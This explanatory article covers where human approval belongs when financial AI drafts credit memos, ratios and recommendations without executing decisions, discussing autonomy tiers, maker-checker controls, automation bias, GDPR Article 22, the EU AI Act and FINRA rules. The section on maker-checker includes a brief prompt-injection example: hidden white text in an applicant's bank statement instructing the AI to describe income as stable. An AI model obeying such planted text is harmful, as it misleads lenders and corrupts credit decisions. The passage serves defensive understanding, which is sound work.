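# Human approval of financial AI outputs that inform decisions but do not execute them

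## Financial AI that informs decisions without executing them

Banks, brokers, insurers and asset managers often use artificial intelligence (AI) to produce documents or numbers rather than to carry out transactions. The software computes ratios from a company's accounts, summarises a customer's file, drafts a credit memo, ranks alerts by how suspicious they look, or recommends refusing a loan. A person, or sometimes another system, then makes the decision. A decision-support output is any figure, summary, draft, ranking or recommendation that informs a financial decision but does not carry it out.

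Many of the newer systems are AI agents. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which returns text, an agent plans a series of steps and uses other software, such as a database, to carry them out. Some agents can change the systems they access, while others have read-only scope, meaning they can retrieve data but not change it. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert describes the agents that US brokerage firms have begun to use under the oversight of FINRA, their self-regulatory body. One of the risks he lists is that agents may act without human validation and approval.

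Decision support appears to address that risk because a person stands between the output and the action. How well it does so depends on what the person does with the output and whether the firm has put them at the right point in the process. A firm can set this point by defining an approval boundary, which a given class of output may not cross until a named person has approved it. The mechanism that holds the output back until then is called an approval gate.

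### One loan application, from records to letter

A hypothetical bank receives 2,000 loan applications a month from sole traders, people who run a business in their own name without forming a company. An AI assistant prepares every file.

1. The assistant retrieves the applicant's records: the application form, bank statements, tax returns and a credit report.
2. It computes ratios, such as monthly debt payments as a share of monthly income.
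3. It drafts an assessment of the business, how its income has moved and what might go wrong.
4. It recommends approval, refusal or a limit on the amount.
5. A loan officer reads the assessment and decides.
6. The officer enters the decision in the loan system, which is the bank's official record.
7. The bank sends the applicant a letter with an offer or a refusal.

The assistant's output is everything it produces, including the recommendation. The decision is the officer's choice whether to lend. Execution is the step that changes a position, payment, contract, official record or customer's standing, so here it begins with the entry in the loan system.

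Reliance is harder to see. A person or system relies on an output by acting on it without checking it again, and the point of reliance is the first step where this happens. Suppose the assistant reports that an applicant earns £3,000 a month and pays £900 towards debts, a ratio of 30%. It has missed a second loan that takes another £450 a month, so the true ratio is 45%, and the bank's policy is to refuse anyone above 40%. An officer who reads the draft carefully, finds it sensible and approves the loan has made a decision based on a number that nobody checked. The missed loan is a material error, meaning one large enough to change the decision based on the output.

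*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026), an academic prototype, comes close to this pipeline. It combines a model that estimates the probability of default, a tool that explains which facts about the applicant raised or lowered the estimate, a search of the lending policy, and database queries about the wider loan portfolio. A human reviewer makes the final decision. The system labels an applicant a predicted default when the estimated probability is 0.23 or higher. Its classifications were correct for 65.44% of 56,311 loans from 2018.

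That figure makes the label look a little more reliable than it is. Tiwari also reports the share of loans that defaulted (15.75%) and the F1 score, which combines the share of defaults the system finds with the share of its default predictions that are correct. These figures imply that the system labelled about 39% of borrowers as defaults, and that roughly three in four of them repaid. A lender may still be right to turn them down, since one default can cost more than several good loans earn. But someone has to make that judgement, and an officer who sees only the words "predicted default" cannot tell where it was made.

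Thresholds also make recommendations sensitive to small changes in a score. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports an experiment on credit data from FICO, the US credit-scoring company, in which a routine model refresh changed one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to move it across the lending policy's cut-off.

### How much an agent does alone, and what it may do

Describing an assistant as one that "only advises" is imprecise. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more exact vocabulary. The paper is a working draft, circulated for comment in September 2026. Hsu is a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, the head of the agency that regulates US national banks. The paper's main proposal is the Profile, a written claim about what a particular agent may do and under what controls. Two elements of the Profile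 help classify decision support.

One is the autonomy tier, a grade based on how much the agent does without a person and who takes over when the agent cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Example from Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests only; a person performs the task itself | Nobody needs to: the person is already doing the work | Drafts a summary of an earnings call, which an analyst publishes under their own name |
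| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | The person | Drafts one client email, which a relationship manager edits and sends |
| T2 | Works through a task of several steps; a person approves every material action | The person | Gathers and verifies data for a loan application, and pauses before each write to a system |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or at set triggers | The person, after a handoff | Closes low-scoring trade-surveillance alerts and escalates others |
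| T4 | Acts without approval at the time, within limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a safe state; a person hears afterwards | Approves or declines card payments within milliseconds |

The other is the action class, a category of what the agent may do. Hsu and colleagues rank twelve classes roughly by how hard their results are to undo.

| Class | Examples | How hard to undo |
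|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions, search policy | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Compute | Score, simulate, reconcile | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Memos, emails, draft filings | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Proposed outcomes, escalations | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, customer records | Reversible |
| A6 Submit internally | Close a case, merge code | Partly reversible |
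| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, place a hold | Partly reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire, settle | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Suspicious-activity reports | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and adds risk |
| A12 Delegate | Create further agents | Multiplies what the agent can do |

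Decision support stays within the classes read, compute, draft and recommend. If the invented bank let its assistant enter decisions in the loan system, it would be granting A5 or A6. Sending the applicant the letter would need A7, and paying out the loan would need A9. The label "fully reversible" applies to drafts and recommendations only until someone relies on them. Once the bank has refused a trader and posted the letter, deleting the recommendation does not reverse the refusal.

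Sorting systems by the actions they can take also separates their power to act from the capability of the model. On this basis alone, Hsu and colleagues rank a fully autonomous agent that can only read data as lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, although they add that sensitive data can raise the reading agent's risk considerably. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency takes a similar approach in its November 2026 guide for bank examiners. According to the law-firm analysis in PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), the guide ties risk to how much freedom a system has, so a crude program that can initiate payments can be a greater hazard than a far stronger model that only helps employees write memos.

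The tiers fit decision support less neatly. The definitions seem to place it in T0, where the assistant reads and suggests, or T1, where it helps with one thing at a time when a person asks. But Hsu and colleagues give a T2 rating to an agent that triages alerts about possible financial crime, because it works each alert from end to end before an analyst sees it. The agent has read-only access to customer data and may only read, compute, draft and recommend. The analyst must approve before anything happens to the case.

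The loan assistant does the same with an application. Its powers make it a T0 tool, but by analogy with the alert agent it is T2. The draft does not settle which grade applies, but T2 seems better for the invented bank because it requires the bank to check how carefully people review the assistant's work. At T0 a person performs the task, so there is no approval to examine. At T2, Hsu and colleagues want the approval log to show that reviewers take time, sometimes edit and sometimes reject. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, they reclassify the agent as T3. The four action classes therefore mark out decision support. T0 and T1 cover its simple forms, and an assistant that prepares a whole case belongs at T2.

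Han uses a shorter scale with four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. In lending, an agent that assists retrieves credit data, and one that recommends proposes loan terms. An agent that acts with approval issues the terms after a person has agreed to them, and an autonomous agent approves, denies or prices the loan itself. Decision support covers the first two levels, and its upper limit is easy to identify because the agent starts to carry out the decision at the third. The loan assistant can be classified as "recommend" without debating whether it does end-to-end work.

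Han focuses on the evidence that each rung requires. The same model can summarise an applicant's file for a human reviewer or deny the loan, but if it denies the loan, the bank must be able to explain and reconstruct the decision months later. This is a useful warning against judging a system by its model. But the ladder ranks systems by the authority the bank has formally granted them. If the officer accepts all 2,000 recommendations without reading them, the assistant stays at "recommend" on the ladder. The tiers would reflect this change because they depend partly on how reviewers behave.

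### What financial firms use now

The largest lending deployment with public details is at DBS, the Singapore bank. In August 2026, after a pilot with 150 employees, it began extending a system for corporate credit assessments to about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. Specialised agents perform more than 70 tasks on annual reports, industry research and internal records, and produce the first draft of a credit memo. DBS says that memos and related credit work can take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, and it aims to cut that time by at least 30%. No results are public yet.

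Nimish Panchmatia, DBS's chief data and transformation officer, said in Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own* that the draft is not ready for approval, and that the relationship manager questions it through a chat interface and asks for the evidence behind its conclusions. The credit manager then reviews the draft and makes the final decision, according to The Business Times' *CEO Tan Su Shan on how agentic AI is transforming the bank*. Panchmatia said DBS is holding back autonomy because the capability of agents is advancing at, "for argument's sake", five times the speed of the means to govern them.

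Other adoption figures are large but give less information about decisions. According to BNY, a US custody bank cited by Hsu and colleagues, 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an internal platform with more than 125 live uses. The best market-wide count comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which found that 75% of firms were using AI. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported that, in the same survey, 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making and only 2% were fully autonomous. That leaves about 45% with no automated decision-making. The survey predates most of the agents in this section, and the UK authorities have a new one under way.

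### Maker-checker when the maker is a machine

Long before finance used AI, it had a control in which one person prepares work and another approves it. Citi calls this dual approval when explaining it to commercial customers. A "maker" creates a request, and a "checker" examines and approves it. Citi's reasoning is that everyone eventually makes a mistake, and a second person helps to catch it, along with anything suspicious. Banking rules often call this the four-eyes principle, which the Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* describes as segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. Software can also enforce it. Oracle's corporate-lending system requires another user with the right permissions to authorise every operation, according to the manual page *Maker – Checker*.

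Maker-checker relies on two people, so using an AI assistant as the maker leaves only the checker. DBS avoids this because a relationship manager works on the draft before a credit manager decides. At the hypothetical bank, the loan officer is the only person who sees the file.

The maker also had to read the sources. A relationship manager at DBS used to go through a 120-page annual report, a sustainability report of about the same length and the client's financial statements. Someone who has read all of this knows what the memo leaves out, but someone who starts from a finished draft has to go back to the sources to find out. A fault in how the assistant reads one bank's statements also recurs in every file that contains them, whereas a tired clerk's misreading affects a single statement.

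Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can also weaken the review. Hsu and colleagues point to decades of research in which people who monitor a competent system grow slow and disengaged. After weeks of fluent, accurate assessments, the officer has little reason to open the bank statements.

Text that would not fool a person preparing the same work can also mislead an AI system. In prompt injection, the system wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. For example, an applicant could upload a statement with a line in white type, invisible on the page, that tells the reader to describe the income as stable. A clerk would not see the line, and would ignore it if they did, but an AI assistant might follow it. Limiting the assistant to read-only access would not help, because the error would be in the draft it writes.

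The most obvious difference is speed. If an officer needs 20 minutes to check an assessment against the records, checking 2,000 a month takes about 667 hours, the full working time of more than four people. A human maker needs hours to write each assessment, which limits how many reach the officers. The assistant drafts much faster, so when applications double, the drafts double too, but the officers' hours stay the same. The bank then has to pay for more officer time, or its officers read faster, or they decide some files on the recommendation alone.

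## Finding where an output becomes a decision

The officer who approved a loan on a debt ratio of 30%, when the true figure was 45%, had read the whole assessment. But nobody had checked the list of debts used to calculate the ratio, which contained the error. People often check one part of a document and trust the rest, so a bank that wants to know where its decisions are made has to trace individual figures and statements through the pipeline as well as whole documents.

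### Tracing an output to its users

Four questions locate the point of reliance and settle where a review belongs. The bank asks them about each output in turn.

1. Who or what uses the output?
2. After that use, who could still change the result, and at what cost?
3. How often do they change it?
4. Which use is the first that would be costly to reverse? The review goes before that one.

The list of users has to include software. Suppose an engineer at the bank notices that officers spend hours on applications with ratios above 40%, which the lending policy requires them to refuse, and adds a rule that refuses these automatically. The assistant still only reads, computes, drafts and recommends, but the rule now acts on its ratio without checking it against the bank statements, as an officer could. If the assistant counts a loan that an applicant repaid last year, it adds £450 to real monthly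 payments of £1,000. On an income of £3,000, the ratio is then 48% when it should be 33%, and the bank refuses the applicant before anyone has read the file.

Other AI agents belong on the list too. Han points out that when one agent passes its output to another, the later result depends on the earlier one, and that rearranging the agents can change the outcome even if the model stays the same. A bank therefore has to redo the list whenever it rearranges the pipeline. If it reviewed the list only when the model changed, it would miss the engineer's new rule.

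Changing a result takes time, access to the records and the authority to act. An officer can reject a recommendation with one click, but may need 20 minutes with the bank statements to judge whether to reject it. A clerk who prepares the letters might notice something odd but have neither access to the records nor the authority to hold the letter. The process chart may show both as safeguards, though only the officer can act as one.

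The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists reversibility among the factors that affect an agent's risk. Reversibility here means how easily anyone can undo the changes an agent makes to data and systems, which becomes harder once a change has triggered an obligation such as a contract. Taken literally, this factor hardly applies to the loan assistant, which modifies nothing. For decision support, the bank has to ask how easily anyone can undo what a person or system does with the output.

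The third question is whether officers check the files in practice. Suppose the assistant recommends 600 refusals a month and officers overturn six. The assistant may be nearly always right, or the officers may have stopped looking, and the bank can't tell which from the override rate alone. Until it has evidence that officers check the files, it is safer to treat the recommendation as the point of reliance.

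Not every point of reliance needs a reviewer. The ratio calculation relies on the list of debts, but the assistant can rerun it in seconds if someone corrects the list. For a file that reaches an officer, the first use that is hard to reverse is the entry in the loan system, because the letter and the bank's reports all draw on it. For a file caught by the engineer's rule, the first such use is the automatic refusal. In both cases the reviewer has to check the earlier work that the document is based on. An officer asked for approval just before the entry will catch a missed loan only by comparing the listed debts with the credit report.

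Banks can easily underestimate the cost of wrongly refusing a loan. The borrower goes elsewhere, perhaps at a higher rate, and the bank never learns that they would have repaid. A wrongly approved loan is easier to notice because the borrower may default.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

Protection under European data-protection law also depends on how people use an output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The bank's 2,000 applicants are sole traders, who count as individuals, so rules of this kind cover all of them. The rules would not cover the companies that DBS assesses in its corporate credit memos.

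The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said that its contractual partners made the decisions.

In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) did not accept that this put the score outside Article 22. It applied three conditions. There must be a decision, a term the Court read broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. The decision must rest solely on automated processing, which SCHUFA's scoring plainly did. It must also affect the person significantly. On this last condition, the Court relied on the referring German court's finding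 that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the consumer's score was insufficient. Since the lender drew strongly on the score, producing it was itself a decision.

The Court also considered the argument that scoring is only preparatory and that the bank makes the decision later. It thought this reading would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not owe the applicant an explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not know how the agency calculated the score.

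Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. A contract that assigns the decision to the lender therefore gives limited assurance that the output is not itself a decision. An output's status can also change without any change to the software. If officers question the assistant's recommendations in their first month but accept nearly all of them by their twelfth, the same output may have become a decision.

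It is less clear how far the ruling applies within a single firm. The Court stressed that three parties were involved, and a bank that runs its own assistant can obtain the explanation itself, so the gap that worried the judges is smaller. But if the bank's officers accept recommendations without considering the files, its refusals could still be challenged as solely automated, whether or not the recommendations themselves count as decisions.

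Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A later case settled what explanation the person can demand. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court's press release on case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. An appropriate explanation could include how far different data would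 have changed the result. If the firm claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

For the applicant with the repaid loan, a good explanation would list monthly payments of £1,450 and show that the ratio would have met the limit if the payments had been £250 lower. The applicant would probably spot the old £450 loan at once. Such an explanation can reveal an error that no employee had a chance to catch, but only after the bank has refused the loan.

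According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, if the result Dun & Bradstreet communicated to the customer differed from the result of the actual profiling, the company must explain the profiling it actually carried out. This is harder if the model has changed since. In Han's credit experiment, the refreshed model's explanation did not account for the earlier refusal. The bank therefore needs to keep the inputs and the model version from when it relied on the output, because it may have to explain that step.

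### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

The SCHUFA judgment came after the UK left the EU and does not bind UK courts, and Parliament has since rewritten the UK version of Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which contains the new provisions, has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person such as their economic situation. The loan assistant profiles applicants in this way, so the bank must be able to explain what its officers contribute beyond the profile.

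The UK rules are more permissive than the EU's. A lender may make significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Much stricter conditions apply when a decision rests even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or trade-union membership. Those conditions could matter when an assistant reads bank statements, which can show payments to a clinic, church or union.

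The Act does not define meaningful involvement, although ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count. For now, the main guidance comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data-protection regulator. It published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) on 31 March as a consultation draft, which will inform a statutory code of practice. The law firm Edwin Coe said in its commentary *AI and recruitment* that the final guidance was due later in the year.

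In one chapter of the draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, the ICO uses "decision" broadly to cover a conclusion or outcome that is reached after consideration or analysis and may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A recommendation to refuse a loan could fit that description. In another chapter, *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO warns that organisations that misidentify the actual decision can more easily misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. Its example is an insurer that infers from drivers' social media posts whether they are safe, turns the answer into a risk score and bases the premium on it. If an employee approved the final policy document without questioning the score, the approval would come after the score had already been used to set the premium.

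Recruitment offers the best evidence that organisations make this mistake. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that many had described their tools as decision support, but that in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement. This was a small group and none of the evidence concerned lending, but an employer sifting hundreds of applications is in much the same position as a bank with 2,000 loan files.

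### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, and attaches duties such as human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

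The loan assistant remains high-risk even if an officer makes every decision, although drafting credit assessments for someone else to decide on sounds like the last of these. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals, and the assistant evaluates each trader's economic situation. A separate tool that only converted scanned statements into tables might qualify, because it would not assess anyone. A bank could split the two functions, but the part that assesses applicants would still be high-risk.

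### Decisions that nobody sees

An approval gate does not protect against harm from something the system did not produce or from an output that never reached a person.

Unflagged cases are the clearest example. Suppose the assistant also looks for altered bank statements and flags 100 of the month's 2,000 applications. The fraud team examines those 100. If there are 20 altered statements among the other 1,900, the team will miss them however carefully it examines the flagged files. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, suggest financial fraud detection as a case where people can monitor the system and intervene periodically. That is reasonable for day-to-day operation, but the people monitoring the system have nothing to react to when it misses a fraud. The bank also has to send the team a random sample of unflagged files, preferably mixed in with the flagged ones so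 that reviewers do not know which they are reading.

Ranking can have the same effect when reviewers run out of time. At 20 minutes a file, officers with 600 hours a month can check 1,800 applications. If the assistant sorts 2,000 applications by how likely they are to succeed, the 200 at the bottom go unchecked. If it sorts them again the next month with new applications, many of the same people may stay at the bottom. The bank has not refused them, so there is no refusal for anyone to approve. The ICO treats a hospital system that sorts patients by urgency as automated decision-making if staff are not meaningfully involved, and Edwin Coe calls the ranking of job candidates a textbook example. A delayed loan may matter less than delayed treatment, but a trader who needs stock for December can miss the season's sales. A maximum waiting time that applies regardless of rank solves most of the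 problem.

Summaries can hide decisions in a different way, because the reader cannot tell what was left out. The ICO says that using generative AI to summarise a meeting will not, in most cases, have a significant enough effect to bring it within the rules. Summarising a loan applicant's finances can have a larger effect. If the assistant leaves out a trader's seasonal fall in income, the officer may approve repayments the trader cannot make in February. Han's scale places retrieving credit data for an officer at the lowest level of authority, yet choosing which facts to pass on can determine the outcome. Software can compare the number of debts in the credit report with the number in the draft and hold the file if they differ, but it cannot list every fact that might matter, so an officer still has to review some files starting from the original records.

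When a score feeds an automatic rule, the problem in SCHUFA arises again. The bank can have a person consider the score and decide whether to refuse, or it can accept that the refusal is automated and provide the legal safeguards. The worst option is to do neither because the assistant's documentation still describes it as advisory. To avoid doing this by accident, the bank can require approval for every new use of an output, including uses by internal software. The engineer would then have had to ask before connecting the ratio to a refusal rule.

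### Where a review can sit

A reviewer can check the source data, the draft, the recommendation, the entry in the official record or the message to the client, and will catch different errors at each stage.

Checking the source data stops a mistake before it spreads into the ratio, the draft and the recommendation. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that causes later steps in a supply chain to order too much or too little stock. The reviewer also sees the figures before reading a persuasive account of them. If comparing the listed debts and income with the records takes five minutes per file, checking 2,000 files a month takes about 167 hours, a quarter of the time for a full check. But correct figures can still lead to a bad assessment.

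Reviewing the draft covers the reasoning and suits documents that other people will reuse. The accounting firm PwC does this with an internal tool that drafts sections of reports. In IMDA's published case study, human reviewers refine the text and approve it "before reliance or further use", checking its accuracy, completeness and fit with established methods. But omissions are hard to spot in a draft unless the reviewer also has the sources open.

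When the recommendation is ready, the officer can weigh everything together, including information the assistant never received. A lender's judgement is most valuable at this stage, which is also when the suggested answer is most likely to influence the officer.

Entry in the official record is a natural point to require approval because software can enforce it. A lending system that already requires a second user to authorise each operation can refuse to save a decision without that authorisation. Correcting an error before the entry is made changes only the officer's own file, but correcting it afterwards means finding every letter, report and system that used the entry. However, the second user may only check that the fields match the form, which would not reveal a missed loan.

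The last chance to stop an error is just before the output is sent to the client, and IMDA includes sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. A check at this point can catch a letter addressed to the wrong person or a refusal that gives the wrong reason, but it is too late to start assessing the credit. The person checking the letters may not have the bank statements and will be under pressure to send them out.

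For most lending pipelines, the best combination is probably a short check of the source figures, which the later review is unlikely to repeat, and a full review of the recommendation before the official entry. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, offers a way to vary these checks by type of case. Before letting an agent handle its IT support requests, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the safest 60% automatically, subject to audits, and does not handle the riskiest 10%. A bank is most likely to skip the question about realistic review, but adding an approval step does not give officers the time they need to check the outputs.

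The table applies the four questions to the loan pipeline, including the automatic refusal rule and the ranked queue.

| Output | Next user | Who could still change the result, and at what cost | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts and income taken from the records | Ratio calculation | An officer, by opening the records; the assistant reruns the ratio in seconds | Short check against the credit report and statements, before the ratio reaches the rule or the officer |
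| Debt ratio above 40% | Automatic refusal rule | Nobody, unless the applicant complains | A person considers the file before the refusal takes effect, or the bank treats it as an automated decision |
| Queue order | Officers | A team leader, by moving files; applicants at the bottom bear the delay | Maximum waiting time, and a sample of low-ranked files |
| Draft assessment | Officer | The officer, with about 20 minutes in the records | Read with the sources open, as part of the review of the recommendation |
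| Recommendation | Officer | The officer, until the entry in the loan system | Full review and recorded approval before the entry |
| Decision entered in the loan system | Letter and internal reports | A second authorised user, who must also correct whatever has used the entry | Gate before the entry is saved |
| Letter | Applicant | The bank can reopen the case, but cannot undo a loan taken elsewhere or a missed season | Match the letter to the recorded decision and reasons |

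The short check has to come before the full review because, under the automatic rule, the ratio can lead directly to a refusal. If the bank removed the rule, the officer could do the check as part of the full review.

### Where OCBC put its reviewers

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published in May 2026, includes one detailed example from a bank, a tool that drafts source-of-wealth memos at Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private banking arm. Relationship managers and compliance staff prepare these memos to set out how a client came by their money. The AI system reads tax submissions, company annual reports, property documents and dividend statements supplied by the client, then drafts the memo according to internal guidelines and benchmarks. The bank wants to make the analysis more consistent and complete and to reduce manual work.

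The agents do narrow tasks (extracting information, drafting and checking) and run only when a predefined workflow starts them. IMDA reports that people review the work at critical decision points. At the one it names, a person checks the results for accuracy after the system has assessed the income and financial documents. Designated reviewers then validate and approve the final results. The system does not make credit, onboarding or risk decisions.

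The early review makes sense for a source-of-wealth memo because the memo relies on many small facts, such as a salary in one year and the sale of a property in another. If the system reads a dividend of $80,000 as $800,000, the memo may explain the client's fortune neatly, and a reviewer who sees only the finished text has no reason to doubt it. Someone comparing the extracted figure with the dividend statement can catch the mistake in a minute. At final approval, a person has to judge whether the whole account is believable.

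The case study does not report how often reviewers correct the extracted data or reject a memo. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the system is advisory in practice, which in SCHUFA depended on what lenders did with the score. The case study also does not cover documents the client chose not to supply. A reviewer can confirm that every figure in the memo matches its source and still miss an undisclosed debt or business partner, so the final approver also has to ask which documents should have been in the file.

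## Which outputs the rules require a person to approve

A firm can choose most of its review points, but laws and industry rules require some. Most of these rules are older than generative AI and apply to a document however the firm produced it. For example, a qualified supervisor at a US brokerage must approve an advertisement before it goes to the public, whether an employee or an AI assistant wrote it.

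Lending rules give banks more discretion over human approval. US and EU law both regulate how a bank refuses a loan, but neither generally requires a person to approve every refusal. The invented bank therefore has to decide which outputs need a person's approval by working out what kind of review would let it meet its legal duties.

The rules on credit, client communications, suspicious-activity reports and certified accounts are binding, so an authority can enforce them. Most of what financial supervisors have written specifically about AI is guidance, which describes good practice.

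### Consumer and small-business credit

In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. It covers business loans as well as consumer loans, so it would protect the bank's 2,000 sole traders if the bank lent in the US. The lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant they can ask for them. Businesses with annual revenue above $1 million have weaker rights and must ask for the reasons in writing.

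Regulation B lets lenders decide by credit score and does not require a person to approve a refusal. But a lender explaining a refusal can't just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. The official commentary on the regulation also requires the reasons to come from the factors the scoring system scored or, if a person made the decision, from the factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed.

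Suppose the assistant recommends refusing a trader because of her debts. The officer agrees with the refusal, but because her income has fallen for six months. If the assistant then writes the letter from its own recommendation, the letter gives the wrong reason, even though her debts are high. The bank can prevent this by having the officer record the reasons first and the assistant draft the letter from that record. An officer who accepts the recommendation without opening the file has a bigger problem, because they have not reviewed any factor the letter could cite.

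The lender must keep the application, the information it used in its evaluation and the notice for 25 months, or 12 months for most business credit. The assistant's draft assessment probably belongs in that record because the officer used it.

The EU's AI Act covers oversight of the system and places duties on both the provider, which develops it, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own loan assistant is both. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it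 uses the system in decisions about them.

Authority is the easiest of these to grant only on paper. If a team leader questions every officer who departs from the assistant's recommendation but never those who follow it, officers will rarely override the assistant, even though they are allowed to.

Neither article requires a person to approve each output. Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a remote biometric identification, but it has no such rule for credit. A lender could meet both articles by having officers supervise the assistant and step in when something looks wrong. Data-protection law gives the lender a reason to review individual files, because a refusal that nobody considers can count as solely automated under the SCHUFA ruling and the UK test of meaningful involvement.

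These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes credit assessment and the pricing of individuals' life and health insurance. The credit entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to a separate tool that only looked for altered bank statements.

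### Client communications and research

FINRA has the clearest approval rules for AI drafts. Its Rule 2210 sorts a brokerage's written communications by audience, which determines whether a person must approve them before or after use.

A communication that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and a registered principal must approve it before the firm uses it. A registered principal is a supervisor who has passed FINRA's qualification exams. Only a person can hold that registration, so an AI system that checks another AI system's work cannot give the approval. The firm must keep the communication, the dates of its first and last use, the principal's name and the approval date for at least three years.

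Correspondence is a message sent to 25 or fewer retail investors in the same period. Under Rule 3110, FINRA's general rule on supervision, the firm may review correspondence after sending it and concentrate on the riskiest messages. The firm may also wait until after sending to review posts in interactive online forums and retail messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm, such as a notice that an office is closing. For material that goes only to institutional investors, the firm writes its own review procedures. If these don't require a principal to review every item before first use, the firm must train its staff in the procedures and check that they follow them.

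AI makes the 25-person limit harder to apply. A market commentary sent to 20 clients counts as correspondence, but a principal must approve the same text before it goes to 30. An AI assistant can easily write a slightly different version for each of 200 clients. A firm that treated these as 200 separate letters would avoid prior approval while giving everyone the same advice. It is safer for a principal to approve the shared content before the assistant personalises it, and for the firm to check a sample of the finished letters for anything the assistant added.

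FINRA is also unusually specific about what counts as a review under Rule 3110. The record must identify the reviewer, the communication, the date and any action the firm took on a significant problem. Opening a message is not enough. A principal may delegate the reading but remains responsible for it. Many approval gates for AI outputs would fail this standard because they record only when an officer opened a draft and clicked "approve", which is little better evidence of review than a log of opened emails.

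Equity research has further rules. Under Rule 2241, a document counts as a research report if it analyses the shares of a company or industry and gives enough information to base an investment decision on. An AI summary of an earnings call can count as one if it also analyses what the results mean for the share price. A principal or a supervisory analyst, who holds a separate qualification, must approve the report before publication.

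Rule 2241 also restricts who may approve research. Investment bankers may not review or approve it before publication, because they might want favourable coverage of a company whose business they are trying to win. A firm that routes AI drafts to whichever senior person is free could easily break this rule, so its approval gate needs to list who is barred from approving as well as who is allowed to.

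Under Regulation AC, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, a research report must also include the analyst's certification that it accurately reflects their own views. An analyst who uses an AI draft can certify it honestly only after deciding whether they agree with it. If the draft rates a company a "buy" and the analyst has no opinion on it, correcting the figures does not make the certification true.

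### Suspicious-activity reports

Banks must tell the authorities when they suspect a customer of money laundering or certain other crimes. AI systems can gather the transactions, compare them with the customer's history and draft the narrative of the report, but filing it goes beyond decision support.

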